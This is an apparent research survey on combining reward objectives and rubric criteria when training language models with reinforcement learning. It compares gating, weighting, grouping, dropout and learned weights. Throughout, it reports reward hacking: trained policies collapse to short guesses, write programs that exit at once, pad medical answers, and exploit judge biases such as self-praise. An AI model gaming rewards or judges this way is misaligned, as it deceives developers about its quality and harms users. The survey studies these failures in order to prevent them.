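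| Rule | Brevity, 4B | Brevity, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 | 0.387 |
| Constraint | 0.222 | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
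| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| Gating (TAG) | 0.581 | 0.453 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

When the rewards were weighted equally and one of them rewarded brevity, both models stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess of about nine tokens. With gating, the 4B model's answers averaged 175 tokens, 44% shorter than with correctness alone, and pass@4 fell by only 5 points.

A safe weight is hard to find. With the negative-answer reward, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked almost perfectly on the 4B model but failed on the 1.7B model. A developer could hardly have predicted this from the models' initial ability, since the 4B model initially solved slightly fewer problems. On the 1.7B model, the negative-answer reward took over at every weight tested from 0.1 to 0.5, though it took longer at smaller weights.

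The minimum doesn't reward short wrong answers, but it also doesn't reward right answers longer than 200 tokens, so training doesn't encourage the policy to learn long solutions even when a problem requires them. Gating avoids this by giving long right answers half credit. The size of the bonus mattered little. On the 1.7B model with the brevity reward, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as λ ranged from 0.25 to 4.

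A KL penalty didn't solve the problem at either strength tried. With a coefficient of 0.01, the equal-weight policies still collapsed, and with a coefficient of 1 they barely learned. Values in between might have worked better.

Only the brevity runs test sound objectives, because Li and colleagues used the reward for negative answers to imitate a flaw in a grader. The brevity results look less disastrous if the developer wants answers that are both right and short. On the 4B model, 20.7% of answers met both conditions when correctness and brevity had equal weights, compared with 11.8% when training used correctness alone. Gating did better than either, at 33.2%.

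### Programs, larger models and a looser limit

The programming experiments followed a similar pattern. Correctness meant passing all the tests, and the extra reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds. On the 4B model, pass@4 was 0.593 with correctness alone, 0.350 with equal weights and 0.595 with gating. On the 1.7B model, the figures were 0.325, 0.096 and 0.355. With only 185 held-out problems, gating's small leads over correctness alone could easily be due to chance. The gated programs ran faster than those from correctness-only training, by 11% on the 4B model and 14% on the 1.7B model.

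In another set of runs, the extra reward went only to programs that finished in under 3 milliseconds, and no correct program was that fast. With equal weights, the models learned to write programs that exit immediately, and pass@4 fell to 0.108 on the 4B model and to zero on the 1.7B model. With gating, it stayed at 0.585 on the 4B model and 0.335 on the 1.7B model.

Brevity was less harmful in some of the other models. Two Llama models had a 128-token limit, and the larger one, with 8 billion parameters, learned to reason within it when trained with equal weights. Its single-attempt accuracy was roughly 55% to 62%, compared with 77% when trained on correctness alone. Gating also lowered the Llama models' accuracy, to 66% for the smaller and 63% for the larger.

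A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a looser limit of 512 tokens finished at 58% with equal weights, 66% with gating and 71% with correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward and equal weights, the same model did about as well as with correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4%. A shorter experiment would have missed the failure.

All the extra rewards were simple pass/fail tests that the researchers had designed, and correctness always deserved priority. It is not obvious how to use gating when two objectives matter equally. Gating also needs an accurate anchor, as the earlier example of invented citations showed, so an exact answer check is a safer anchor than a learned judge.

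TAG can choose the anchor automatically. It trains a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and picks the reward that moved the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. This method chose correctness in every experiment, and the other rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far. But a reward that every answer already satisfies would produce no movement, so the method could choose something trivial, such as whether the answer is in English. A developer who knows which objective matters most has little reason to use automatic selection.

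### Rules built for other problems

Constraints and per-objective normalization did badly in this comparison, but they were designed for other problems. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop optimizing each score once it was no longer a good guide to the target. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely the model's wording matched a person's reply, and the other checked whether its reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. The target was a separate score that averaged measures of wording and variety.

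Moskovitz and colleagues found that optimizing either reward alone first raised the target score and then lowered it. They fitted a surface to these runs to find the best pair of reward levels. This pair differed from the levels at which the target score peaked for each reward alone, because training on one reward also changes the other. Limits set for each reward separately can therefore be wrong when a developer combines the rewards.

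Their best method kept the policy close to its starting point while holding each reward at its chosen level. The multipliers could become negative, so training pushed a reward back down if it overshot. This method beat a weighted sum with tuned weights and was more stable when training ran three times as long. Choosing the levels jointly also worked better than using each reward's separate peak. The method needs some access to the target to find those levels, and the test was small, with GPT-2 and two rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model, using a gold model to find the limit.

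Li and colleagues tested a different constraint, which required at least half the answers to earn the extra reward but set no upper limit, so it never discouraged short answers. Once most answers were short, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone. The policies still didn't recover, presumably because they no longer produced long solutions for training to reinforce. Removing a bad incentive may therefore not undo its effects, but the experiment provides little evidence about constraints that hold each reward at a chosen level.

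MO-GRPO addresses differences in scale between rewards. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with GRPO's advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy mostly learns from the more variable reward. Normalizing each reward first makes both correlations 0.71.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When a Llama model trained with GRPO translated English into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs weren't in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training, because the readability score rated such text highly. MO-GRPO reduced the share to 5.6%. Repairing the readability score with a large penalty for text in the wrong language worked better, reducing the share to 1.2% under ordinary GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO.

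However, putting objectives on the same scale doesn't make them equally easy, and normalization can favor a rare shortcut. Suppose that three of eight answers are right, one is wrong but earns a reward for being negative, and the other four earn nothing. GRPO with equal weights gives the negative answer and each right answer an advantage of 1. MO-GRPO gives the negative answer 1.87 and each right answer 0.91, because only one answer earned the negative-answer reward. Ichihara and colleagues warn that equal weighting can be a problem when one objective deserves priority or some reward models are less reliable.

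Li and colleagues didn't test *GDPO* or the joint reward model of Zhang, Liu and colleagues. GDPO probably shares MO-GRPO's weakness, but its experiments show that adding a correctness reward to a brevity reward doesn't always end in collapse. The experiments used a limit of 4,000 tokens, which leaves room for many full solutions. Correctness fell early in training, while the models learned to meet the limit, and then recovered.

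The same experiments provide earlier evidence for gating, which here means giving the length reward only to right answers. DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 55.4% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, before training. Training with GDPO and a separate length reward lowered this to 53.1%, but gating the length reward raised it to 57.7%. Gating also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training. Without gating, reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. With gating, lowering the weight steadily weakened the limit's effect, so developers could use the weight to choose how short they wanted answers to be.

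## Does grouping rubric criteria into levels make a reward harder to game?

Many tasks have no objective like the correctness of a mathematics answer, which a program can check and which plainly comes first. For these tasks, developers often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular prompt. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and an aggregator turns the marks into a reward. The usual aggregator is a weighted sum:

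reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights)

Some criteria describe things an answer shouldn't do and have negative weights. If the result falls below 0, the reward is 0.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a rubric for answering a message from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing concrete urgent warning signs is worth 10 points. Repeating the patient's statement that the pain followed a car accident is worth 8, and describing whiplash as a common injury is worth 7. An answer that includes the two easier points but omits the warning signs therefore scores 5 points higher than an otherwise equal answer that lists the warning signs but omits the easier points.

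Adding a level is one way to prevent this. The aggregator first combines the related criteria within each group, using a stricter rule than a sum, and then combines the group scores.

### What the weighted sum did in training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports on Qwen3-4B policies trained with GRPO on medical prompts and tested on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, using two scores. *Coverage* is the weighted-sum score on criteria specific to each conversation, similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria written by practising physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The judge for both scores came from a different model family than the training judge.

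Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was to avoid wordy referrals that could distract the user from seeking care.

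The incentive to game the weighted-sum reward was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. With a judge from the training judge's family, the appropriateness score fell from 78.0 to 69.8, a much smaller drop. Two judges that compared answers without a rubric both chose the untrained model more often, in 66% and 94% of decided pairs.

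### Grouping the same criteria

The paper's method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. A group counts only if the answer satisfies every criterion in it. If q is 1 for a satisfied criterion and 0 otherwise, then

- group score = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ
- reward = sum of (group weight × group score) / sum of group weights

A group's weight is the total weight of its criteria. For a criterion that describes something to avoid, q is 1 if the answer avoids it.

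Multiplying the scores within a group changes how much reward the policy gains from improving on each criterion. Suppose a group has five criteria worth 2 points each, in a rubric worth 20. The policy satisfies each of the four easy ones 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, independently. With a weighted sum, raising any of these probabilities by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected reward. With the product, the same improvement adds 0.033 for the hard criterion (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9⁴), about nine times the 0.0036 it adds for an easy one (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9³ × 0.1).

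The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
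| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost in appropriateness, or about a third. The full method recovered 10.8 points. It also rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a *failure clause*, which names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

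Grouping may not be necessary, because a judge that read the whole list and gave one overall score from 1 to 10 did just as well. The criteria in a group may not all have to hold either, because a version that gave partial credit for each group also did just as well. In all the successful rules, no criterion adds a fixed number of points on its own. Tripling the weights of the critical criteria still gave each criterion a fixed number of points, and it didn't help. Halving the length limit didn't help either, although the answers became 42% shorter.

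Grouping also moves the tradeoff from individual criteria to groups without removing it, because the reward still adds the group scores together. ProRubric's groups for the car accident question are recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that never recommends urgent care can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, and its appropriateness score was 17 points below the untrained model's.

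A KL penalty made grouping more useful. With a coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric scored 30.5 for coverage and 48.0 for appropriateness, while the weighted sum scored 27.7 and 27.9. At 0.04, both policies stayed close to the untrained model.

### When the judge is wrong

The problem could also lie with the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much false credit a policy gains from its judge during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with weighted-sum rewards, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, three frontier models checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and a new credit counted as false only if all three rejected it.

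Under the weak judge, the share of new credits that were false rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise under the weak judge in medicine, so a more capable policy didn't prevent it.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In the most common case (33%), the judge credited a criterion that had several requirements after finding only some of them. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same for both.

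This type of error is a particular risk for grouping. In ProRubric, the judge reads a description of the whole group and returns a single verdict, instead of marking each requirement separately and having a program multiply the marks. If the judge overlooks one missing requirement, the answer gets the group's full weight.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of a judge's bias by adding one deliberately. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score if the answer had a chosen feature. The four features they tested were certain words, a blessing, self-praise and a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings.

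Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without it raised the score to 47.4. The rubric was the same in both cases, so a biased judge can be enough to cause the failure. Grouping the criteria could not have prevented it, because the bonus was added directly to the final score and an aggregator can limit only the errors in the scores it receives.

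Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the setting. It tended to begin sooner when answers with the rewarded feature were about as likely to be good as other answers early in training. When answers with the feature were less likely to be good, as with self-praise, training for quality discouraged the feature and delayed the hacking.

Developers may be able to spot the problem without a panel of stronger judges. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to do what the rubric describes without having it in the prompt. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference panel's score peaked. The training judge's score was not a useful warning sign because it kept rising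 until the end of the run or close to it. Wang, Hao and colleagues instead had a language-model agent search the training logs for signs of hacking. Even without access to the bias bonus, the agent estimated when hacking began with an average error of 20 steps.

### How one wrong mark spreads

The judge could instead mark each criterion separately, with a program passing the group only if every criterion is met. But then each criterion adds another chance to reject the group wrongly. Suppose a group has eight criteria, the average in the car accident rubric, and the judge misses a satisfied criterion 5% of the time and credits an unsatisfied one 10% of the time, with independent errors.

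| Criteria actually satisfied | Expected score, equal-weight sum | Expected score, all must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.74 | 0.007 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.53 | 0.00008 |

If a judge recognizes each met criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect answer fails a rule requiring all eight criteria about a third of the time, because 0.95⁸ is 0.66. If all 32 criteria were in one group, it would fail 81% of the time. Perfect answers would fail less often if the judge's errors tended to occur together. If the judge missed either all eight criteria or none, a perfect answer would pass 95% of the time. The all-must-hold rule reliably denies credit to an answer that misses one criterion, but it adds almost no reward when the policy improves from meeting four criteria to six.

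The single-group version of ProRubric had a similar shortage of feedback, even though its judge gave one verdict. In about two-thirds of its sets of eight sampled answers, every answer got the same reward, so those sets provided no training signal for GRPO.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, looked for a rule between the two extremes. Their concern is that some criteria make sense only if another holds. An answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence well, for example, if its facts are wrong. They had a language model link each such criterion to its conditions and compared three ways of using the links:

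- *Flat aggregation* ignores the links and takes the weighted sum.
- *Hard gating* gives a criterion no credit if its condition fails.
- *GEAR*, their probabilistic method, discounts the criterion according to how likely its condition is to hold.

If p is the judge's score for a criterion and c is the adjusted score of its condition, both between 0 and 1, then GEAR sets

adjusted score = p × (c + (1 − c) × λ)

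with one such factor for each condition. λ is the share of credit that survives when the condition fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies at all.

Suppose criterion B depends on A, and C depends on B, with each worth 10 points. The judge marks A as unmet and the other two as met. Flat aggregation gives 20 points, GEAR gives 14.4 if the links are weak prerequisites and 5.6 if they are strong, and hard gating gives 0. If the answer really fails A, it deserves none of this credit, and 0 is the right score. But if the judge was wrong about A, the answer deserves 30 points, and hard gating removes all of them because of one mistake. The aggregator receives the same marks in both cases, so the best λ depends on how often the judge wrongly marks A as unmet.

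Lv and colleagues trained two policies with each rule and averaged their scores over medical, writing and legal benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, flat aggregation scored 66.4, hard gating 64.0 and GEAR 72.6. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9. In 300 cases labelled by people, GEAR reduced false credit by 88% compared with flat aggregation. It kept 65% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, while hard gating kept 23%. Which criteria are linked also matters, since randomly rewired links did slightly worse on HealthBench than no links at all.

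Most of these scores come from a stronger judge applying the benchmark's rubric, so they wouldn't reflect any harm the rubric doesn't cover. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether an expert would trust them.

Hard gating did worse than a sum here, whereas grouping did better than a sum in the ProRubric experiments. A likely reason is that under hard gating one wrong mark affects every criterion that depends on it, while ProRubric's judge makes one decision about each group as a whole. The judges also differed. Lv and colleagues' training judge had only 8 billion parameters, so it may have made more mistakes for the gates to spread.

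### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes the aggregator without adding levels. At each training step, it removes a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria and computes the weighted sum of the rest. All answers sampled for a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger judge scored them on separate benchmarks. In the 8B medical run that kept all the criteria, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% late in training. Dropping about half the criteria barely changed the peak (31.5%) but raised the late average to 30.1%. In science, it raised the late average from 50.4% to 57.4%. But it made no difference to the 1.7B model's late medical score.

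Dropout adds noise to the reward without changing which criteria it favours on average. Suppose one answer beats a baseline answer by 10 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the single-criterion lead and about 1.6 for the ten-criterion lead. This extra noise should slow progress towards exploiting a single criterion, though Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

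Dropout leaves the average incentive unchanged, so it should slow the decline but not prevent it. That happened in science, where the 8B model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout but 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random dropping. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways, dropping each criterion independently with probability 0.5 removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes the requirement half the time, and this version did better in both subjects at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the sampled answers led to a late medical score of 27.0%, lower than in the run with no change.

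### Criteria, judges or aggregation?

Part of the decline in overall quality came from the weak judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced it with the strong one, the decline shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points on a seven-point scale in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the strong-judge medical run, frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

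Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining harm to the criteria. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% to criteria that rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Their explanation is plausible, but they used only a weighted sum, so their experiment can't separate the effects of bad criteria from those of bad aggregation. The judges also had instructions to rate conciseness and pay special attention to false claims, which probably made them harsher on long answers.

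*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides a better comparison because some runs changed the criteria and others changed the aggregation. Under the weighted sum, adding one criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, from 26.0 to 34.2. ProRubric's grouping alone raised it by 10.8 points, and the two changes together raised it by 17.1, to 43.1. The separate gains nearly add up to the combined gain, which suggests that the two changes fix mostly different problems. However, the added criterion had an unfair advantage because it describes almost exactly what the physicians' criteria test.

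Criteria can also do some of what an aggregator does, though. Lv and colleagues wrote each condition into the wording of the criteria that depend on it, then took an ordinary weighted sum. Averaged over both policies, this scored 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original criteria and 73.3 for GEAR. Rewording the criteria can therefore provide more than half the gain of a new aggregator. A developer could also rewrite the rubric during training as new faults appear.

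The effect of aggregation depends on how easily a policy can satisfy the criteria. In science, where many criteria require a real derivation, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the full ProRubric method. In creative and practical writing, where a response earned little by merely naming something from the rubric, training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. In medicine, such naming earned about a third as much as adding real substance.

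Rubrics may also be safer for choosing training examples than for supplying a reward, because choosing the best of six answers puts far less optimization pressure on a rubric than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. One comparison fine-tuned the 4B model on existing answers, each the best of six according to a rubric. This model matched ProRubric on coverage and scored 66.3 for appropriateness, above even the untrained model's 54.1. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model learned from finished answers instead of its own attempts. It also lost 5.7 points on a medical exam that doesn't use rubrics.

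## What happens when reward weights are learned while the model trains?

Weights fitted in advance can go wrong because training leads the policy to write answers unlike those in the fitting data. A developer can instead keep updating the weights during training, based on the policy's current answers. This takes two loops: the *inner loop* trains the policy on a weighted sum of rewards, and the *outer loop* adjusts the weights to raise the resulting policy's score on another measure, the *outer objective*.

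### Two loops and one gradient

Let θ be the policy's parameters, w the weights and F the outer objective. The loops then solve a *bilevel* problem:

- inner loop: θ*(w) = the θ that maximizes the expected value of w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ
- outer loop: choose w to maximize F(θ*(w))

The weights affect F only through the policy, so the chain rule gives

dF/dw = (dF/dθ) × (dθ*/dw)

The first factor measures how F changes with the policy's parameters. The second measures how those parameters change with the weights, and it is hard to compute because θ* is the result of a whole training run.

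A common shortcut is to look only one training step ahead. If gⱼ is the gradient of the expected reward rⱼ, a step with learning rate α moves the parameters by α(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …). Raising wⱼ a little therefore moves them along gⱼ, and

dF/dwⱼ = α × (gradient of F · gⱼ)

The outer loop raises a reward's weight if a step towards that reward would also raise F, and lowers it if the step would reduce F.

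*MetaOPD* (2026) applies this to distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. For each batch, it makes a trial update to a copy of the student and measures the copy's loss on reference solutions. It then adjusts the network that weights the tokens and updates the real student using the new token weights. *AMFT* (2025) uses the same shortcut to learn a single weight that balances imitation against reinforcement learning.

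### One flawed reward, three outer objectives

Suppose training can make an assistant's answers more accurate by c and its tone more confident by t. An accurate score rewards c, and a flawed score rewards t. The target is c − 0.5t, because unearned confidence misleads readers. We hold optimization pressure fixed by letting the policy move a set distance from its starting point, so c² + t² = 1.

With equal weights, c and t are both 0.71, and the target is 0.35. The table shows where the outer loop ends up under different outer objectives if the weights can't be negative.

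| Outer objective | Tone weight ÷ facts weight | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 1 | 0.35 |
| The target, c − 0.5t | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mildly flawed, c + 0.5t | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Badly flawed, c + 1.5t | 1.5 | 0.14 |

When the outer objective is the target itself, a step towards a more confident tone lowers it, so the tone weight falls to zero. When the outer objective is badly flawed, that step raises it more than a step towards better facts does, so the tone weight grows. The outer objective then improves slightly, from 1.77 to 1.80, while the target drops by more than half. This is Goodhart failure again, this time from optimizing the weights.

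The mildly flawed objective still improves on equal weights. So an imperfect outer objective can help, but only if it is closer to the target than the starting weights are.

### The optimal reward problem

The idea of searching for a reward is older than language models. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) placed rewards in an evolutionary setting. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) then defined the optimal reward function as the one that leads a given agent to the highest expected *fitness* over a range of environments. Fitness is the outer objective, and the reward is only a means of raising it.

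In one of their experiments, an agent lived in a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. Fitness was the number of meals. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, including some that rewarded the agent only for eating.

The best reward function also encouraged the agent to open boxes. In one version of the experiment, no food appeared during the first half of the agent's life, but the agent practised opening boxes, so it could eat as soon as food arrived. It learned to run back and forth between the boxes. Under the best reward that depended only on eating, the agent mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

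A reward that differs from the target can therefore train a better agent than the target would, because real agents learn imperfectly and have limited time. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Sorg and colleagues with showing that learning a reward can help even when the designer's reward is known, for example because the policy's form is too limited. An outer loop can help even when there is no scoring error to correct.

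The optimal reward is guaranteed to do at least as well as the eating reward, since the search includes both, but only on the fitness score that the researchers chose. Some reward functions kept both boxes open more often than the optimal one but left the agent too little time to eat. If fitness had counted open boxes instead of meals, the search would have picked one of these.

Later work replaced this exhaustive search with gradients. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), Sorg, Lewis and Singh introduced a gradient method in 2010 for agents that plan by looking ahead. In 2018, Zheng, Oh and Singh extended the approach to agents that learn without a model of their environment. Their method learns an *intrinsic reward*, an extra reward added to the task's own.

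### Learning to ignore a misleading bonus

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when a designer adds a bad bonus to a sound task reward. Its method, BARFI, learns how much weight to give the bonus and the task reward in each state, and its outer objective is the task reward alone. BARFI estimates how a change in the reward would shift the end point of inner training by using the fact that the policy's gradient is zero there, instead of taking the one-step shortcut.

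The table compares BARFI with simply adding the bonus and with potential-based shaping, an older method that rewards the agent for changes in the bonus. In CartPole the agent balances a pole, and in MountainCar it drives an underpowered car up a hill.

| Method | CartPole, helpful bonus | CartPole, misleading bonus | MountainCar, helpful bonus | MountainCar, bonus for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
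| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added bonus | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In CartPole, simply adding a helpful bonus to the reward works slightly better than BARFI, but adding a misleading one works very badly, while BARFI does well with both. In a grid world with a bonus of 50 for entering the centre and 100 for reaching the goal, BARFI learned to penalize entering the centre, where an agent could otherwise have circled forever to collect the bonus.

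The odd results for shaping come from a fixed rule that happens to turn a constant bonus into a penalty. Shaping adds γ × (next bonus) − (current bonus), where the discount factor γ is just below 1. An agent that earns the same bonus b at every step therefore receives −(1 − γ)b, a small penalty for the behaviour the designer meant to encourage.

BARFI's outer objective had no flaw, like the one in the second row of the toy case. The results, which come from small simulated environments, show that an outer loop can discard a bad reward when a good one is available to check it against, but not how to find the good one.

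### Weights that follow the proxies

Recent methods for language models often learn reward weights from the same rewards that they combine. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two such methods in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with pass/fail rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

One method multiplies all the rewards by the same number, between 0.5 and 2, without changing their relative weights. After each step, it sets the multiplier for the next step based on whether the policy's validation scores extend the set of best tradeoffs found so far. GRPO's normalization should cancel this multiplier unless the reward includes a KL penalty. Yet one GRPO run with the multiplier averaged 85.0% accuracy and 619 tokens, compared with 83.2% and 701 tokens without it. If the multiplier did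 cancel, the difference was due to chance.

The other method changes the weights themselves. It computes an *influence* for each reward,

Iⱼ = gⱼ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)

and multiplies the reward's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with Iⱼ, before rescaling the weights to sum to 1. This is the one-step rule with F equal to the unweighted sum of the same rewards. The outer objective therefore contains no fresh information about the target, and any flaw in a reward is also in the score that sets its weight.

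A reward's influence also includes the squared length of its own gradient. If two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 3, their influences are 1 and 9, so the reward with the longer gradient gains weight even if it is the flawed one. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, though, the weights moved in a sensible direction. The weight on conciseness, which the model learned quickly, fell from one third to about one fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

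With GRPO, the gradient method matched the best fixed weights on accuracy (83.6%) and used fewer tokens (650 against 831). With REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, it raised accuracy from 76.4% to 80.2% and also shortened the answers. The test problems were new, but they were scored by the same rules used in training. This is still a valid test of accuracy, because the accuracy rule compares each answer with the known one, but the clarity rule couldn't detect answers that only looked clear. With two other models, shortening answers reduced accuracy and the method helped little.

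In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) dropped the outer objective. Their stage-aware weighting makes each reward's weight proportional to that reward's *coefficient of variation* (standard deviation divided by mean) over the current batch. They reason that once the policy has mastered an objective, the remaining differences in that objective's scores are mostly noise, so training should shift to objectives whose scores still vary.

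They trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with rewards for correctness and format, and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a separate benchmark. The table gives overall accuracy in percent.

| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal weights | 32.55 | 36.27 |
| GRPO, gradient-based weights | 33.41 | 35.60 |
| GRPO, stage-aware weights | 33.53 | 36.35 |
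| GDPO, equal weights | 33.82 | 35.58 |
| GDPO, gradient-based weights | 33.93 | 36.43 |
| GDPO, stage-aware weights | 34.02 | 36.62 |

Stage-aware weights scored highest every time, but they beat equal weights by only about a point or less, and the test subsets contain only about 3,300 cases. A stronger argument for the method is that it added less than 3% to the time per training step, while the gradient method added about 160% to 190%. He and colleagues also reported gains on summarizing Reddit posts, but the same language model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gains could come from the trained model exploiting that judge better.

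For a pass/fail reward with success rate p, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when half the answers succeed and nearly 10 when one in a hundred does. Weighting by this coefficient therefore favors rewards that are rarely earned. This helps with a hard objective such as correctness, but it would give the same boost to a newly discovered trick for fooling a judge. The coefficient also changes when a constant is added to every score. Reward models have arbitrary zero points, so weights computed from their scores would be partly arbitrary too.

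### Letting a model write the reward

In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) searched over formulas instead of only weights. A small language model, the *proposer*, wrote formulas that add, subtract, multiply or divide several component scores. The researchers trained a separate policy with each formula. The proposer's reward was the share of validation tasks that the policy completed, so the proposer learned from past trials which kinds of formula work.

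This method, DERL, needs no gradient through the inner training, but it needs many inner runs. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the search took 16 steps with eight formulas per step, for a total of 128 training runs before the final one.

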